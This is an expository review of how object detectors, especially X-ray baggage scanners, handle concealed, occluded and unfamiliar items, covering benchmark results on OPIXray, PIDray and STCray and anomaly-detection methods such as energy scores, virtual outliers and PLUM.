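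The account comes from Phil Root, whom DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) names as the programme's manager. That announcement describes a weeklong experiment with Marines in California but does not mention the game, which may have taken place at another time. In *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), DARPA told Business Insider that the story appeared to describe an early prototype test and that the next experiment "exceeded expectations" in a far more challenging environment, but it gave no figures for either. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023.

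In an interview on Texas Public Radio (2026), however, the journalist Katrina Manson described a Pentagon system for analysing drone video that detected someone hiding faster than a human analyst did. Neither her account nor that of the Squad X test includes a detection rate. The Squad X test shows that such a failure can happen and suggests a cause, which researchers could test by filming the same people walking and somersaulting in the same place.

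### Whether coverage determines which evasion succeeds

The Squad X story is often told as an illustration of a general claim, that the coverage of a detector's training data determines which attempts to evade it succeed. The claim rests on four premises:

1. The detector reliably finds objects concealed in ways that its training data cover.
2. It usually misses objects concealed in ways that the data lack.
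3. People who want to evade it know which ways the data lack, or can find out.
4. At least one of these ways is practical, meaning that the object still works and no other part of the system catches it.

Image classifiers can fail even on views within the range covered by their training data. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million images of 3D objects, with camera positions and lighting drawn evenly from a known range. They trained classifiers on these images, then searched the same range for views that caused errors. They found errors for more than 71% of the correctly classified images they tried by moving the camera an average of only 1.83%, and for 42% by changing the lighting.

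These were classifiers rather than detectors, and their accuracy was at most 82% to begin with. The search also relied on a computer's very precise control of the camera, which a person packing a bag does not have. Still, the training images covered the whole range evenly, with 1,000 images of each object, so no obvious gap explains the errors. PIDray's guns are a less artificial example, because a detector scores low on them despite thousands of training examples. Attributing every such failure to an unnoticed gap in the training data would make the claim circular, just as calling every missed object out of distribution would.

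Broader training data also does not help when the sensor records nothing of the object. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it or knock it down. No collection of stop-sign images would then help the car detect the sign, so it would need other information, such as a map that marks the junction. For the Marines under the box, more training data could at best have taught the system to flag moving boxes.

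The premise that detectors usually miss objects absent from their training data is also too strong. Madan and colleagues tested their classifiers on 3D models that were not used in training. The accuracy of a ResNet, a standard image network, fell only from 75% to 70%, and that of a vision transformer was about the same (58% and 59%). The mAP of the detector that Zhao and colleagues tested on unfamiliar shapes fell by 0.06, and the detectors of Gaus and colleagues still mostly worked on images from a second make of scanner. A design absent from the training data may share enough features with the included designs for the detector to find it, so an 80% miss rate is a possible result of a gap in the data but not the expected one.

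The Marines knew the gaps in the training data, but most people who approach a checkpoint have never seen that data and cannot experiment safely. They may fail because they guess wrong, or succeed with a familiar method because the detector makes an ordinary error. A method that would fool the detector can also fail for practical reasons, such as making a guard suspicious.

When the sensor can record a concealment method, a detector tends to miss more objects hidden that way if its training data lack the method. The size of this effect has to be measured for each method. A person who knows which methods the training data lack can deliberately use one of them to hide an object.

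Gilmer and colleagues suggest leaving whole families of changes out of training and then testing the model on them. With 20 methods of concealing an item, researchers could train 20 detectors, each with a different method left out, and compare each one's recall on its missing method with that of a detector trained on all 20. The difference would show how much recall depends on having that method in training. Any misses by the detector trained on all 20 would need another explanation, such as heavy overlap or a sensor that recorded too little. The test would still cover only methods the researchers had thought of, which is one reason to also ask outsiders to try to beat the system in red-team tests.

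## Detection of hidden items in X-ray benchmarks

Three public X-ray datasets test how well detectors find items that other objects obscure. OPIXray contains scans with blades inserted by software, PIDray contains scans of travellers' bags with real objects hidden inside, and STCray contains scans of bags packed according to a plan. On OPIXray and PIDray, detectors score lower when items are obscured or hidden, possibly because the image contains less evidence of the item or because the training data had too few items hidden in that way.

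### Occlusion levels in OPIXray

For *Occluded Prohibited Items Detection* (2020), Wei, Tao and colleagues used professional software to insert knives and scissors into baggage scans. An international airport trains its inspectors with images made this way. Software can imitate overlap by multiplying the fractions of the beam that each object lets through. If the bag lets through half the beam at some point and a blade lets through a fifth, together they let through a tenth.

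Wei and colleagues sorted the 1,776 test images into three levels of occlusion. They then tested SSD, a one-stage detector from 2016, with and without an added module that emphasises edges and materials. The scores are mAP50:

| Occlusion | Test images | SSD | SSD with module |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or slight | 922 | 0.755 | 0.779 |
| Partial | 548 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Severe or full | 306 | 0.663 | 0.708 |

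SSD's score fell by 0.09 from the first level to the last. The drop is modest because a covered object often keeps its outline in an X-ray image. The module helped most at the highest level, which suggests that these images still contained information that SSD alone did not use.

The three groups contain different images, so differences between the bags or blades may account for part of the drop. Occlusion also doesn't explain why some classes score higher than others. SSD scored highest of the five classes on scissors, with an AP of 0.93, even though 22% of the test scissors are in the most occluded group, compared with 17% of all items. These counts, from Wei and colleagues, conflict with their description of scissors as the least occluded class.

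The module's benefit shrank as detectors improved. It raised overall mAP50 by 0.031 for SSD, by 0.010 for YOLOv3 and by 0.004 for FCOS, the strongest of the three. When Cani and colleagues added it to the newer YOLOv8, the score fell from 0.868 to 0.790 on OPIXray and from 0.897 to 0.815 on PIDray. On OPIXray, but not on PIDray, they also changed the training settings. Two transformer-based detectors with no parts designed for X-ray images reached 0.928 on OPIXray, the best result in their comparison.

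### PIDray's easy, hard and hidden sets

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-World Prohibited Item Detection*, set up scanners from three manufacturers at airports and stations. They put prepared prohibited items in volunteers' bags at security and scanned the bags, which gave them real luggage with known contents. They produced 47,677 images in just over three months, using between 2 and 15 physical objects for each of the twelve classes.

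They divided the test images into three sets. The 9,482 easy images contain one prohibited item each, the 3,733 hard images contain several, and the 5,005 hidden images contain items that someone hid deliberately. Isaac-Medina and colleagues trained six detectors on the same training images and measured mAP50 on each set. The last two columns show AP for guns alone:

| Detector | Easy | Hard | Hidden | Guns, easy | Guns, hidden |
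|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with transformer backbone | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.765 | 0.506 | 0.756 |
| YOLOX | 0.879 | 0.883 | 0.695 | 0.334 | 0.666 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.861 | 0.868 | 0.716 | 0.099 | 0.645 |
| CenterNet | 0.835 | 0.837 | 0.566 | 0.278 | 0.568 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.827 | 0.848 | 0.633 | 0.158 | 0.655 |
| FSAF | 0.809 | 0.843 | 0.599 | 0.088 | 0.550 |

Every detector did worst on the hidden set. The Faster R-CNN lost 0.141 from easy to hidden, while CenterNet lost 0.269, almost twice as much. (For these two detectors, the published class scores on the hidden set average more than the published mAP. One class score in each row is far out of line with the other detectors' and is probably a misprint.)

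Having several items in one image, as in the hard set, made little difference. Five of the six detectors scored slightly higher on the hard set than on the easy one, partly because their gun scores rose. But the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested were less accurate on the hard set under the stricter mAP50:95 metric. Cascade Mask R-CNN, for example, scored 0.709 on the easy set, 0.640 on the hard set and 0.480 on the hidden set.

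In *PIDray*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) added 76,809 scans without prohibited items to the dataset. They argue that detectors trained mostly on bags with prohibited items make more errors on bags without them. On the extended dataset, their method raised the mAP50:95 of Cascade Mask R-CNN from 0.719 to 0.745 on the easy set and from 0.468 to 0.530 on the hidden set, narrowing the gap from 0.251 to 0.215.

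A single score for all of PIDray obscures this gap, because only 27% of the original test images are in the hidden set. A detector that found 95% of the items in the other images and 70% of the hidden ones would find about 89% overall. Cani and colleagues count PIDray among the less challenging datasets, based on overall scores. *GSA-YOLO* (2026) describes separate tests on the three sets, which better show how well a detector finds hidden items.

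### Why hidden guns scored higher

All six detectors scored higher on guns in the hidden set than on guns in the easy set, and no other class improved substantially for all six. Including guns in the average therefore understates how much hiding lowered scores for the other classes. Without guns, the Faster R-CNN's mAP falls by 0.18 from the easy set to the hidden set instead of 0.14, and CenterNet's falls by 0.32 instead of 0.27.

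Size is a more plausible explanation than concealment for why the hidden guns were easier to detect. The guns in the easy set are typically much larger than those in the training data, while the hidden guns are not.

The errors within the hidden set support this explanation. Five of the six detectors missed guns whose median area was 1.6 to 2.2 times that of all the hidden guns, close to the size of the guns in the easy set. Isaac-Medina and colleagues describe the missed guns as smaller than the rest, but the formula they give for their figures implies that they were larger. The detectors therefore seem to have had trouble with guns that looked larger than those in training, and the easy set contains more of these larger guns.

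Wang and colleagues had at most 15 guns, and PIDray contains 3,757 labelled examples of them, so each gun appears at least about 250 times on average. One or two guns that appeared mainly in the easy set could explain the difference in size.

Guns are also rarer in the easy set, at 4% of the items compared with 10% in the hidden set. If a detector found 80% of the guns in both sets and drew a false gun box on 2% of the images without guns, its precision for guns would be 0.64 on the easy set and 0.82 on the hidden set. But rarity matters only if the detector draws many false boxes. Handcuffs are about as rare as guns in the easy set, yet all six detectors reached an AP of about 0.99 on them.

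Comparing exposed and hidden guns that appear the same size in the image would show whether hiding lowers gun scores, as it does for most other classes. Comparing the same physical guns would be better, but that requires a record of which gun is in each image.

### What a planned dataset can reveal

Velayudhan and colleagues spent about 3,109 hours packing, scanning and labelling the 46,642 bags in STCray. The dataset has 20 threat categories and one for bags without threats. The researchers included explosives and 3D-printed guns because they thought existing datasets represented such threats poorly.

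For each scan, the protocol specifies the type of bag and the class of threat, then the item's position and angle. It then sets the level of clutter, from minimal to heavy and including deliberate concealment, before adding ordinary belongings. A caption records the main choices, including how much of the item is covered.

Planning the scans lets researchers separate factors that occur together in collected data. Suppose a detector finds 95% of one knife design and 60% of another, and clutter has no effect on either. If the first design makes up 80% of the knives in tidy bags but only 20% of those in cluttered bags, recall will be 88% in tidy bags and 67% in cluttered ones. Clutter would appear to lower recall by 21 points, although the designs account for the whole difference. Averaging over classes would not correct this, because both designs belong to the knife class.

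In a planned dataset, researchers can put each design in tidy and cluttered bags equally often. Recall would then be 77.5% in both, which would correctly show that clutter has no effect. They can also check whether two conditions together do more harm than each does separately. In a collection of ordinary bags, some combinations may be too rare to test.

A planned dataset can't show how often each situation occurs in ordinary luggage, and it contains only the kinds of concealment that its makers thought of. STCray is also a poor test of false alarms, because only 949 of its scans (2%) contain no threat. PIDray's makers used travellers' own luggage, which made the bags more realistic but gave the makers less control over what surrounded each item.

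Velayudhan and colleagues do not break down their main results by amount of clutter, so those results do not show how much concealment lowers detection scores in STCray.

### Low scores on STCray

In *DERA*, Michael, Alansari and colleagues (2026) trained and tested detectors separately on PIDray, STCray and CLCXray, a set of scans with blades and liquid containers. The table gives mAP50 for three of the detectors. Grounding DINO finds objects from written class names, and DERA adds edge features to it.

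| Detector | PIDray | CLCXray | STCray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.184 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.828 | 0.752 | 0.121 |
| DERA | 0.862 | 0.773 | 0.195 |

Velayudhan and colleagues' Faster R-CNN reached 1.5% accuracy in their cross-scanner test, which had no baseline on STCray itself. Michael and colleagues, some of whom also worked on STCray, found that a Faster R-CNN does badly even on STCray's own test images. Much of the failure on other scanners' images may therefore come from difficulty in learning from STCray rather than from the change of scanner, although the two studies used different metrics and may have trained their detectors differently.

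Michael and colleagues describe STCray as extremely cluttered, and concealment probably contributes to the low scores, but the training and test sets also differ in other ways. Velayudhan and colleagues used different hammers in the two sets, and may have done the same for other classes. The training set has more guns than explosives (4,702 to 2,758), while the test set has far more explosives than guns (3,733 to 561). Small objects don't explain the low scores, since DERA's mAP50:95 was only 0.167 even on large ones.

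Scores this far below those on other datasets could also reflect a problem with the labels or the set-up. Testing the detectors on STCray's least cluttered scans would help narrow down the cause. If the detectors did almost as badly on those scans, concealment could not be the main cause.

High scores on one dataset are weak evidence of performance on the others. *CRaFT-XDet* (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026) reports an mAP50 of 0.94 on SIXray for a new detector, but still calls reliable detection under severe clutter and overlap an open challenge.

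### Training with and without concealed examples

None of these studies trained the same detector with and without concealed examples while keeping everything else the same. It is plausible that adding such examples to a dataset makes detectors better at finding concealed items, but these studies have not tested it. A direct test may exist elsewhere, for example on a private dataset.

The drop in performance on PIDray's hidden set doesn't establish whether a lack of training examples is the cause, because Wang and colleagues do not state how many training images contain deliberately hidden items. If none do, missing examples could explain the drop. If thousands do, the more likely causes are evidence lost from the images or a weakness in the detectors.

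STCray's captions would make a direct test possible. Researchers could train one detector on 10,000 scans with little clutter, and another on 5,000 of those scans and 5,000 with concealed items. The two training sets would need the same physical items, classes, positions and bag types. They would also need to be the same size, because otherwise any improvement might come from having more images. Both detectors would then face the same test images, perhaps with results like these:

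| Training images | Recall, exposed items | Recall, concealed items |
|---|---|---|
| Little clutter only | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Half with concealed items | 0.89 | 0.70 |

In this invented result, training on concealed examples raises recall on concealed items by 0.15 and lowers it by 0.01 on exposed ones. The second detector still has a recall gap of 0.19 between exposed and concealed items. That gap could come from evidence missing from the images or from too few examples. Training with several shares of concealed items would help to tell which. Repeating each training run would show how much of the 0.15 gain was due to chance.

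Inserting items with software, as in OPIXray, would make the experiment cheaper and the comparison better controlled, because researchers could place the same blade in the same bag twice, once exposed and once covered. They would need to confirm the result on real scans.

The test would also need physical items that neither detector had seen in training. PIDray's 5,008 hidden items come from at most 180 physical objects, so a detector trained on scans of those objects might improve by learning to recognise them individually.

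## Methods for flagging unknown objects

A system can still be useful on objects outside its training classes if it flags them as unfamiliar. It has to find each object without knowing its class, then score how much the object differs from the training data. Many published methods do only the scoring, on boxes that an ordinary detector has drawn.

Studies of these methods often report two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar object is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar objects that the system wrongly accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

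### The energy score

Softmax discards the overall level of the raw class scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

E = −log(sum of exp(z_i) over all known classes i)

Here z_i is the raw score for class i. Strong evidence for any known class makes the energy low, and weak evidence for all of them makes it high. The system flags whatever has an energy above a threshold. The table applies the formula to a detector with two known classes, using the raw scores given earlier for the cordless drill and the crossbow:

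| Region | Raw scores (handgun, knife) | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Handgun in plain view | 9.0, 2.0 | −9.00 |
| Partly covered handgun | 5.0, 1.0 | −5.02 |
| Cordless drill | 4.0, 1.0 | −4.05 |
| Crossbow | 0.5, 0.2 | −1.05 |
| Bare wall | −2.0, −3.0 | 1.69 |

At a threshold of −4.5, the system accepts both handguns and flags the drill, which softmax labelled a handgun with a confidence of 0.84. But the partly covered handgun is close to the threshold, because a poor view also weakens the evidence. The system flags the crossbow, but also the wall, because the wall looks like neither a handgun nor a knife. High energy alone therefore can't distinguish an unknown object from empty background.

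In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on small photographs in ten classes gave a familiar picture a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a picture from an unrelated collection 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They explain that the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the energy plus the highest raw score. Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher top score, so these differences partly cancel in the softmax confidence. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, the average FPR95 fell from 51% with softmax to 33% with energy.

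The energy score needs no retraining, which is partly why researchers still build on it. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get higher raw scores than others even when the evidence is no stronger. If handguns typically got higher raw scores than knives, an ordinary knife would look more unusual than an ordinary handgun. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average raw score before calculating the energy.

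### Virtual outliers

A detector can also learn the boundaries of its known classes during training. This normally requires examples of unknown objects, but *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) generates artificial ones. It creates them as points in the network's feature space, so it doesn't need to generate images of unknown objects.

The method starts from the features that the detector computes just before its class scores. For each known class k, it calculates the mean μ_k of the features of the training objects, along with one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how the features spread around their means. It then treats the features h of each class as a Gaussian distribution:

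p(h | class k) = N(μ_k, Σ)

Next it draws random points from these Gaussians and keeps only those with very low probability, which lie at the edges of the classes. A small added network learns to separate real training objects from these virtual outliers by their energy, while the detector continues its normal training.

Suppose a single feature has an average value of 5 for handguns, with a standard deviation of 1. Among 10,000 random draws, the least probable one typically lies about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, near 1.1 or 8.9. In the earlier example of a classifier with a single boundary, an object with a value of 9 got a handgun confidence above 0.999 because no training example lay beyond the handguns. Adding outliers near 8.9 can train the network to treat such values as unfamiliar.

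Du and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC and tested it on COCO images of other classes. Adding virtual outliers to the energy score lowered FPR95 from 57% to 48% and hardly changed the detector's mAP on known classes, which went from 0.487 to 0.489. For a detector trained on driving scenes, FPR95 fell from 60% to 44%.

These gains may partly reflect differences between the benchmark's photo collections. Lee and colleagues cite work by Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2025) in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared when the known and unknown objects both came from COCO. According to Isaac-Medina and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues (2023) observed that a point that is improbable for one class may be typical of another, so some virtual outliers may train the network to flag familiar objects as unknown.

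### OLN-SSOS on baggage scans

For anomaly detection, Isaac-Medina and colleagues (2024) replaced the ordinary detector that VOS uses with one designed to find objects of any class. They tested the combination, called OLN-SSOS, on X-ray scans.

The first part, an object localisation network (OLN), learns to predict how well a box fits an object, rather than to separate objects from background. For each box, it predicts c, which measures how well the box is centred, and b, the box's expected IoU with the object. The box's score is √(c × b), so a box with c = 0.9 and b = 0.4 scores 0.6. Because the network learns to predict c and b from boxes that match labelled objects, training does not teach it to score unlabelled objects as background.

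Virtual outlier synthesis fits a Gaussian to each class, but this detector has no classes, so OLN-SSOS uses clusters instead. Before each pass through the training data, the k-means algorithm groups the labelled objects by similar features, ignoring their class names. One group might contain long thin objects and another flat rectangular ones. OLN-SSOS then fits a Gaussian to each group, draws 10,000 points from it and keeps the least probable one as an outlier. At test time, it flags objects whose energy is high for every group.

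The researchers trained the system without firearms and measured whether it would find them and flag them as anomalies. They used SIXray10 and DBF6, a six-class dataset from Durham University. For DBF6, they also withheld firearm parts. The table gives average recall, which is recall averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, with up to 100 boxes per image. FFS is a variant of VOS that generates outliers with a more flexible model than Gaussians.

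| Method | DBF6, known items | DBF6, firearms and parts | SIXray10, known items | SIXray10, firearms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 0.544 | 0.328 | 0.636 | 0.001 |
| FFS | 0.565 | 0.354 | 0.654 | 0.008 |
| OLN-SSOS, boxes | 0.491 | 0.488 | 0.552 | 0.353 |
| OLN-SSOS, outlines | 0.520 | 0.589 | not tested | not tested |

On SIXray10, the first step left nearly all the unknown objects out of the boxes that VOS and FFS had to score. Isaac-Medina and colleagues attribute this to detectors being trained to find only known classes. OLN-SSOS searched more widely, but its recall on known items was lower as a result. It also did worse than VOS on everyday photographs, with an average recall of 0.148 for unknown objects against 0.206, so its advantage in X-ray scans may not carry over to photographs.

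An average recall of 0.353 can understate the share of firearms the system found, because the average includes strict IoU requirements that a loosely drawn box fails. But that figure allows 100 boxes per image, which is generous. With one box per image, average recall for SIXray10 firearms falls to 0.107. Average recall also doesn't measure false alarms. On DBF6, the system flagged tablet computers, which the researchers count as a success because tablets were absent from its training data, but at a checkpoint each one would be a false alarm.

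The system also flags some known objects, because its threshold follows the usual convention of accepting only 95% of them. If a bag contains 20 known objects and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that the system flags at least one.

### Firearms in the post

False alarms are especially disruptive in a sorting office because parcels move through it in a continuous, unordered stream. Gaus, Isaac-Medina and colleagues (2025) applied the two-step design to parcel scans in *Semi-supervised Object-Wise Anomaly Detection for Firearm and Firearm Component Detection*. One network finds objects of any class, and a second identifies the outliers among them. On a UK government evaluation dataset and a collection of parcels the researchers scanned, the system achieved a recall of 77.76%, an accuracy of 75.93% and a false positive rate of 1.98%.

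These three figures can't all describe the same items if accuracy has its usual definition. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall (77.76%) and the share of harmless items correctly passed (98.02%), so it should lie between the two, but it is 75.93%, which is below both. The figures may come from different datasets, or the accuracy may leave out harmless objects that the system correctly ignored.

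The number of false alarms also depends on whether the false positive rate applies to each parcel or each object. If a 2% rate applies to each parcel, an office that scans 10,000 harmless parcels a day gets about 200 false alarms. If it applies to each object, and each parcel contains ten, about 18% of parcels trigger an alarm, or roughly 1,800 a day.

*Unexpected Item in the Bagging Area*, Griffin's talk on research at University College London, describes an earlier system that compared parcel scans with a large sample of ordinary parcels. It detected 90% of firearms but raised false alarms on 18% of ordinary parcels. Another system in the talk, which searched shipping containers specifically for guns, detected 95% of them and raised a false alarm on one container in 120.

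The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, and it gives the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds that a firearm is present. It is 5 for the parcel system (0.90/0.18) and 114 for the container system. If one item in 10,000 holds a firearm, about one alarm in 2,000 is genuine at a ratio of 5, and about one in 90 at a ratio of 114. Containers and parcels differ, and the researchers placed the guns in the containers at random, so the class-specific search may have been easier. Still, a system that looks for anything unusual will generally have more harmless objects to flag than one that looks for guns.

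### Comparing a box only with similar boxes

In late 2026, Lee and colleagues showed that scoring is difficult partly because it compares boxes that should not be compared. A detector's features depend on how large an object appears and whether the edge of the image cuts it off. A small, ordinary car may therefore lie further from the typical car in feature space than a large, unfamiliar animal does.

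An example with invented distances shows how differences in object size can hide unfamiliar objects. Small familiar objects have an average distance of 10 from the known classes and large familiar ones an average of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Unfamiliar objects of either size are 2 further away on average. A single threshold set between the small and large objects flags the small ones, familiar or not, and misses the unfamiliar large ones, whose average distance is only 2. Using one threshold for both sizes gives an AUROC of 0.71, while using a separate threshold for each size gives 0.92 for the same distances.

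Their method, PLUM, sorts boxes into groups by size and by contact with the image border. It measures how far a box's features lie from the nearest class mean, relative to the normal spread of the features, and corrects for the remaining effect of size. Then it ranks the result against n reference boxes of known objects from the same group:

u = (1 + number of reference boxes that look at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

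If only one of 999 reference boxes looks at least as unusual as the new box, u is 2/1,000, or 0.002. PLUM gave this value to the giraffe that Faster R-CNN had labelled a horse, and gave 0.92 to a real horse. If the system flags every box with u below 0.05, it will flag at most 5% of known objects in each group, provided that the reference boxes are statistically similar to the boxes encountered in use.

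That condition held only roughly in the tests, because the reference boxes came from training images. For the detector trained on PASCAL VOC, false alarms ranged from 0.8% to 7.5% across the groups, compared with 0.05% to 20.1% with one set of reference boxes for all sizes. The guarantee also covers only known classes, so it does not limit alarms from harmless new products.

The next table compares AUROC on the standard benchmark. The results in the first three rows come from a Faster R-CNN, while those in the last row, for the method described below, come from a different detector and smaller samples of the images.

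| Method | PASCAL VOC, COCO | PASCAL VOC, OpenImages | Driving, COCO | Driving, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| VOS | 0.896 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.887 |
| PLUM | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.951 | 0.975 |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 0.975 | 0.946 | 0.985 | 0.984 |

In each heading, the training data come first and the source of the unknown objects second. To check whether PLUM was responding to the objects themselves, Lee and colleagues applied it to boxes that contained no object. On the OpenImages test with PASCAL VOC, it still separated the two collections with an AUROC of 0.735, so some of its success there came from differences between the photographs. PLUM also accepted a zebra that looked like a horse as a known object.

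### Checking the label with a second model

*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) checks the detector's labels with a second model, SAM3, a general-purpose vision model that finds objects named in a text prompt. If the detector labels an elephant "cow", the system prompts SAM3 with the word "cow". If SAM3 finds a cow in roughly the same place (an IoU of at least 0.2) with a high enough score, the system accepts the label. Otherwise, it flags the object as unknown.

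SAM3 needs no further training and takes about a tenth of a second per image on a powerful graphics processor. It could also catch some false alarms on weapons. If a detector labelled a cordless drill "handgun" and SAM3 found no handgun there, an operator would know the label was doubtful.

In the standard benchmark, known and unknown objects never appear in the same image. Görnhardt and colleagues therefore also ran the method on the full COCO validation set, where they do. AUROC fell to 0.941, and the method accepted 16% of unknown objects at the threshold that accepted 95% of known ones. In one failure, the detector labelled a pineapple "potted plant", and SAM3 also found a potted plant there.

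SAM3 has no label to check when the detector draws no box. This happened in 37% to 76% of the benchmark images of unknown objects, depending on the detector and the test set. Prompting SAM3 directly with the names of many weapons would avoid the problem, but the operator would have to think of the right names, and the tests covered only photographs.

### Predicting that the detector has missed something

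A detector can also miss a familiar object, such as a person half hidden behind a car, and an unfamiliarity score may not help in such cases. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) instead trained a monitor to predict whether a detector has missed anyone in an image.

Researchers trained a monitor to flag images in which a YOLOv8 detector misses people. They ran the detector on about 64,000 COCO photographs of people and labelled each photograph "safe" if the detector found everyone and "unsafe" otherwise. The monitor receives the detector's internal features and a description of the whole image from DINO, a model that learned general visual features without labels. It converts each into a list of 64 numbers. Training makes the two lists point in similar directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. Two random lists of this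 length are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the researchers expect strange inputs to trigger an alarm by default.

The monitor only rejects the image and doesn't locate the missed person. At a checkpoint, a rejected image would go to a guard. With a threshold meant to reject 5% of safe images, the detector's recall was 84.5% in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images. The higher figure excludes people in rejected images, so the gain has to be weighed against the number of images someone must check by hand.

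Three standard scores for detecting unfamiliar images raised recall to at most 65.5%. Unfamiliarity evidently caused few of the misses in ordinary photographs, and Zimmermann and colleagues cite earlier work that found the main causes were object size and occlusion. If a detector misses a familiar knife under a laptop, the cause may also be size or occlusion, and a failure predictor could then be more useful than an anomaly score.

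However, the monitor raised average recall only from 29.1% to 34.2% on drawings, paintings, tattoos and other images unlike the training photographs. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, which contradicts its own table. A simple score based on the nearest training images reached 32.8% without any labelled examples of misses. A monitor for weapons would need many images in which the detector had missed a weapon, and these are even scarcer than images of weapons.

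### The disguise objection

Anomaly detection appeals to security researchers because smugglers adapt. Andrews (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for Security Imaging*, argues that searching for particular classes of threat is ineffective once people have refined ways of concealing them. Customs officers often find such items because something else, such as a texture or weight, is odd. His system divides a scan of a shipping container into patches and repeatedly splits them into groups by randomly chosen criteria. It gives high anomaly scores to patches that it quickly separates from the rest, on the working assumption that anomalies are "few and different".

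A disguised weapon may not look different from familiar objects, and many unfamiliar objects are harmless. Suppose a weapon looks exactly like a phone to the sensor. Its raw score for "phone" is high, so its energy is low. Its features are close to those of other phones, so PLUM ranks it as ordinary. If the detector labels it "phone" and the system prompts SAM3 with that word, SAM3 also finds a phone. A failure predictor might do better, but only if its training included similar misses.

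Passengers carry new gadgets, medical devices and souvenirs that are missing from the training data. If an anomaly detector flags 5% of ordinary bags because of such items, and also flags 5% of bags containing a disguised weapon, the likelihood ratio is 1, so an alarm does not change the odds that a bag contains such a weapon. Zimmermann and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which frequent false alarms lead people to stop responding. An anomaly detector could therefore make a guard less likely to act on a genuine alarm.

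This objection is decisive against a disguise that is perfect for the sensor in use. It is weaker against imperfect disguises, which may be more common because a weapon has to contain parts that the imitated object does not. It does not apply to undisguised weapons of an unfamiliar design, such as the firearms in the OLN-SSOS tests, which the researchers withheld from training but did not disguise. Those results are therefore evidence about how the system handles new classes and give little indication of how it would handle disguise.

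### Looking inside the object

An X-ray scan may show what a disguise hides, but a system has to examine an object's parts to find it, because the overall shape may be normal. Whole-object methods have had trouble with this. In *Evaluation of a Dual Convolutional Neural Network Architecture for Object-wise Anomaly Detection* (2019), the best detector found six classes of object in baggage scans with an mAP of 0.979, but performance in deciding whether an object contained an anomaly was only 66%.

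*Joint Sub-component Level Segmentation and Classification for Anomaly Detection* (Bhowmik and Breckon, 2022) compares two methods on 7,022 scans of electrical items such as laptops, irons and toasters, some with foreign material inside. The first method isolates the whole item and classifies it as normal or anomalous. The second also divides the item into small regions of similar appearance and classifies each region.

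| Unit classified | True positives | False positives | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole item | 97.3% | 16.6% | 5.9 |
| Regions within the item | 99.0% | 4.5% | 21.8 |

The comparison favours regions, but the rates may not measure the same things. If 4.5% is the share of normal regions flagged, a normal laptop divided into 20 regions would have about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. The classifiers were also trained on examples of anomalous items, so they learned to recognise these kinds of alteration, which is easier than detecting a kind absent from the training data.

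A system that learns only from normal objects would have to learn which parts belong together and where each one goes. *SALAD* (2025), a study of visual inspection, reports that recent methods are very good at finding surface damage such as dents and scratches but struggle with irregular or missing components. Its method explicitly models how an object's parts are arranged. For baggage screening, such a model would need scans of many normal phones and laptops, because their interiors differ between makes and change with each new product.

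Comparing objects with their neighbours needs less prior knowledge. Griffin gives the example of two pallets of lemons in one container that look different from each other, even if neither is unusual for lemons. This works for freight, where identical goods travel together, but is less suited to passenger baggage, which rarely contains many copies of the same item.

A second sensor, such as an X-ray scanner, can add evidence that a camera image lacks. Customs officers likewise notice an object's weight and feel, which no picture records. Suppose a disguise is perfect on camera, so that the camera's likelihood ratio is 1, but an X-ray system flags 60% of such weapons and 3% of harmless objects. The likelihood ratio for an X-ray flag is 20, and it stays at 20 when combined with the camera result. The system must then raise an alarm whenever the X-ray result is suspicious, even if the camera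 image looks normal. Requiring both sensors to flag an object would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss most of the weapons whose disguise works on camera.

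## Methods for widening what a detector covers

Developers with few real examples can choose new ones more carefully, make artificial ones, or start from a model that needs only a few images or a class name. Each approach adds only some kinds of variation.

| Method | What it can add | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted collection | Designs, views and settings that the team knows it lacks | Gaps that nobody has noticed |
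| Inserting threats into harmless scans | New surroundings and overlap | New designs |
| Projections from CT volumes | New views of a scanned object | New designs |
| Synthetic outliers | Many kinds of unfamiliar object | Which of them are dangerous |
| Few-shot learning | A new class | Most of the variety within that class |
| Text labels | Any class with a name | Sensors that the model has rarely seen |

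### Targeted collection

A team can measure recall separately for each design, view and setting, then collect more examples where recall is low. Suppose a detector finds 94% of semi-automatic pistols but only 55% of revolvers, and its training set has 3,000 scans of pistols and 60 of revolvers. Adding 500 scans of varied revolvers in varied bags would supply examples the training set lacks, while another 500 scans of pistols would probably change little. The team should keep some of the physical revolvers out of training for the next test.

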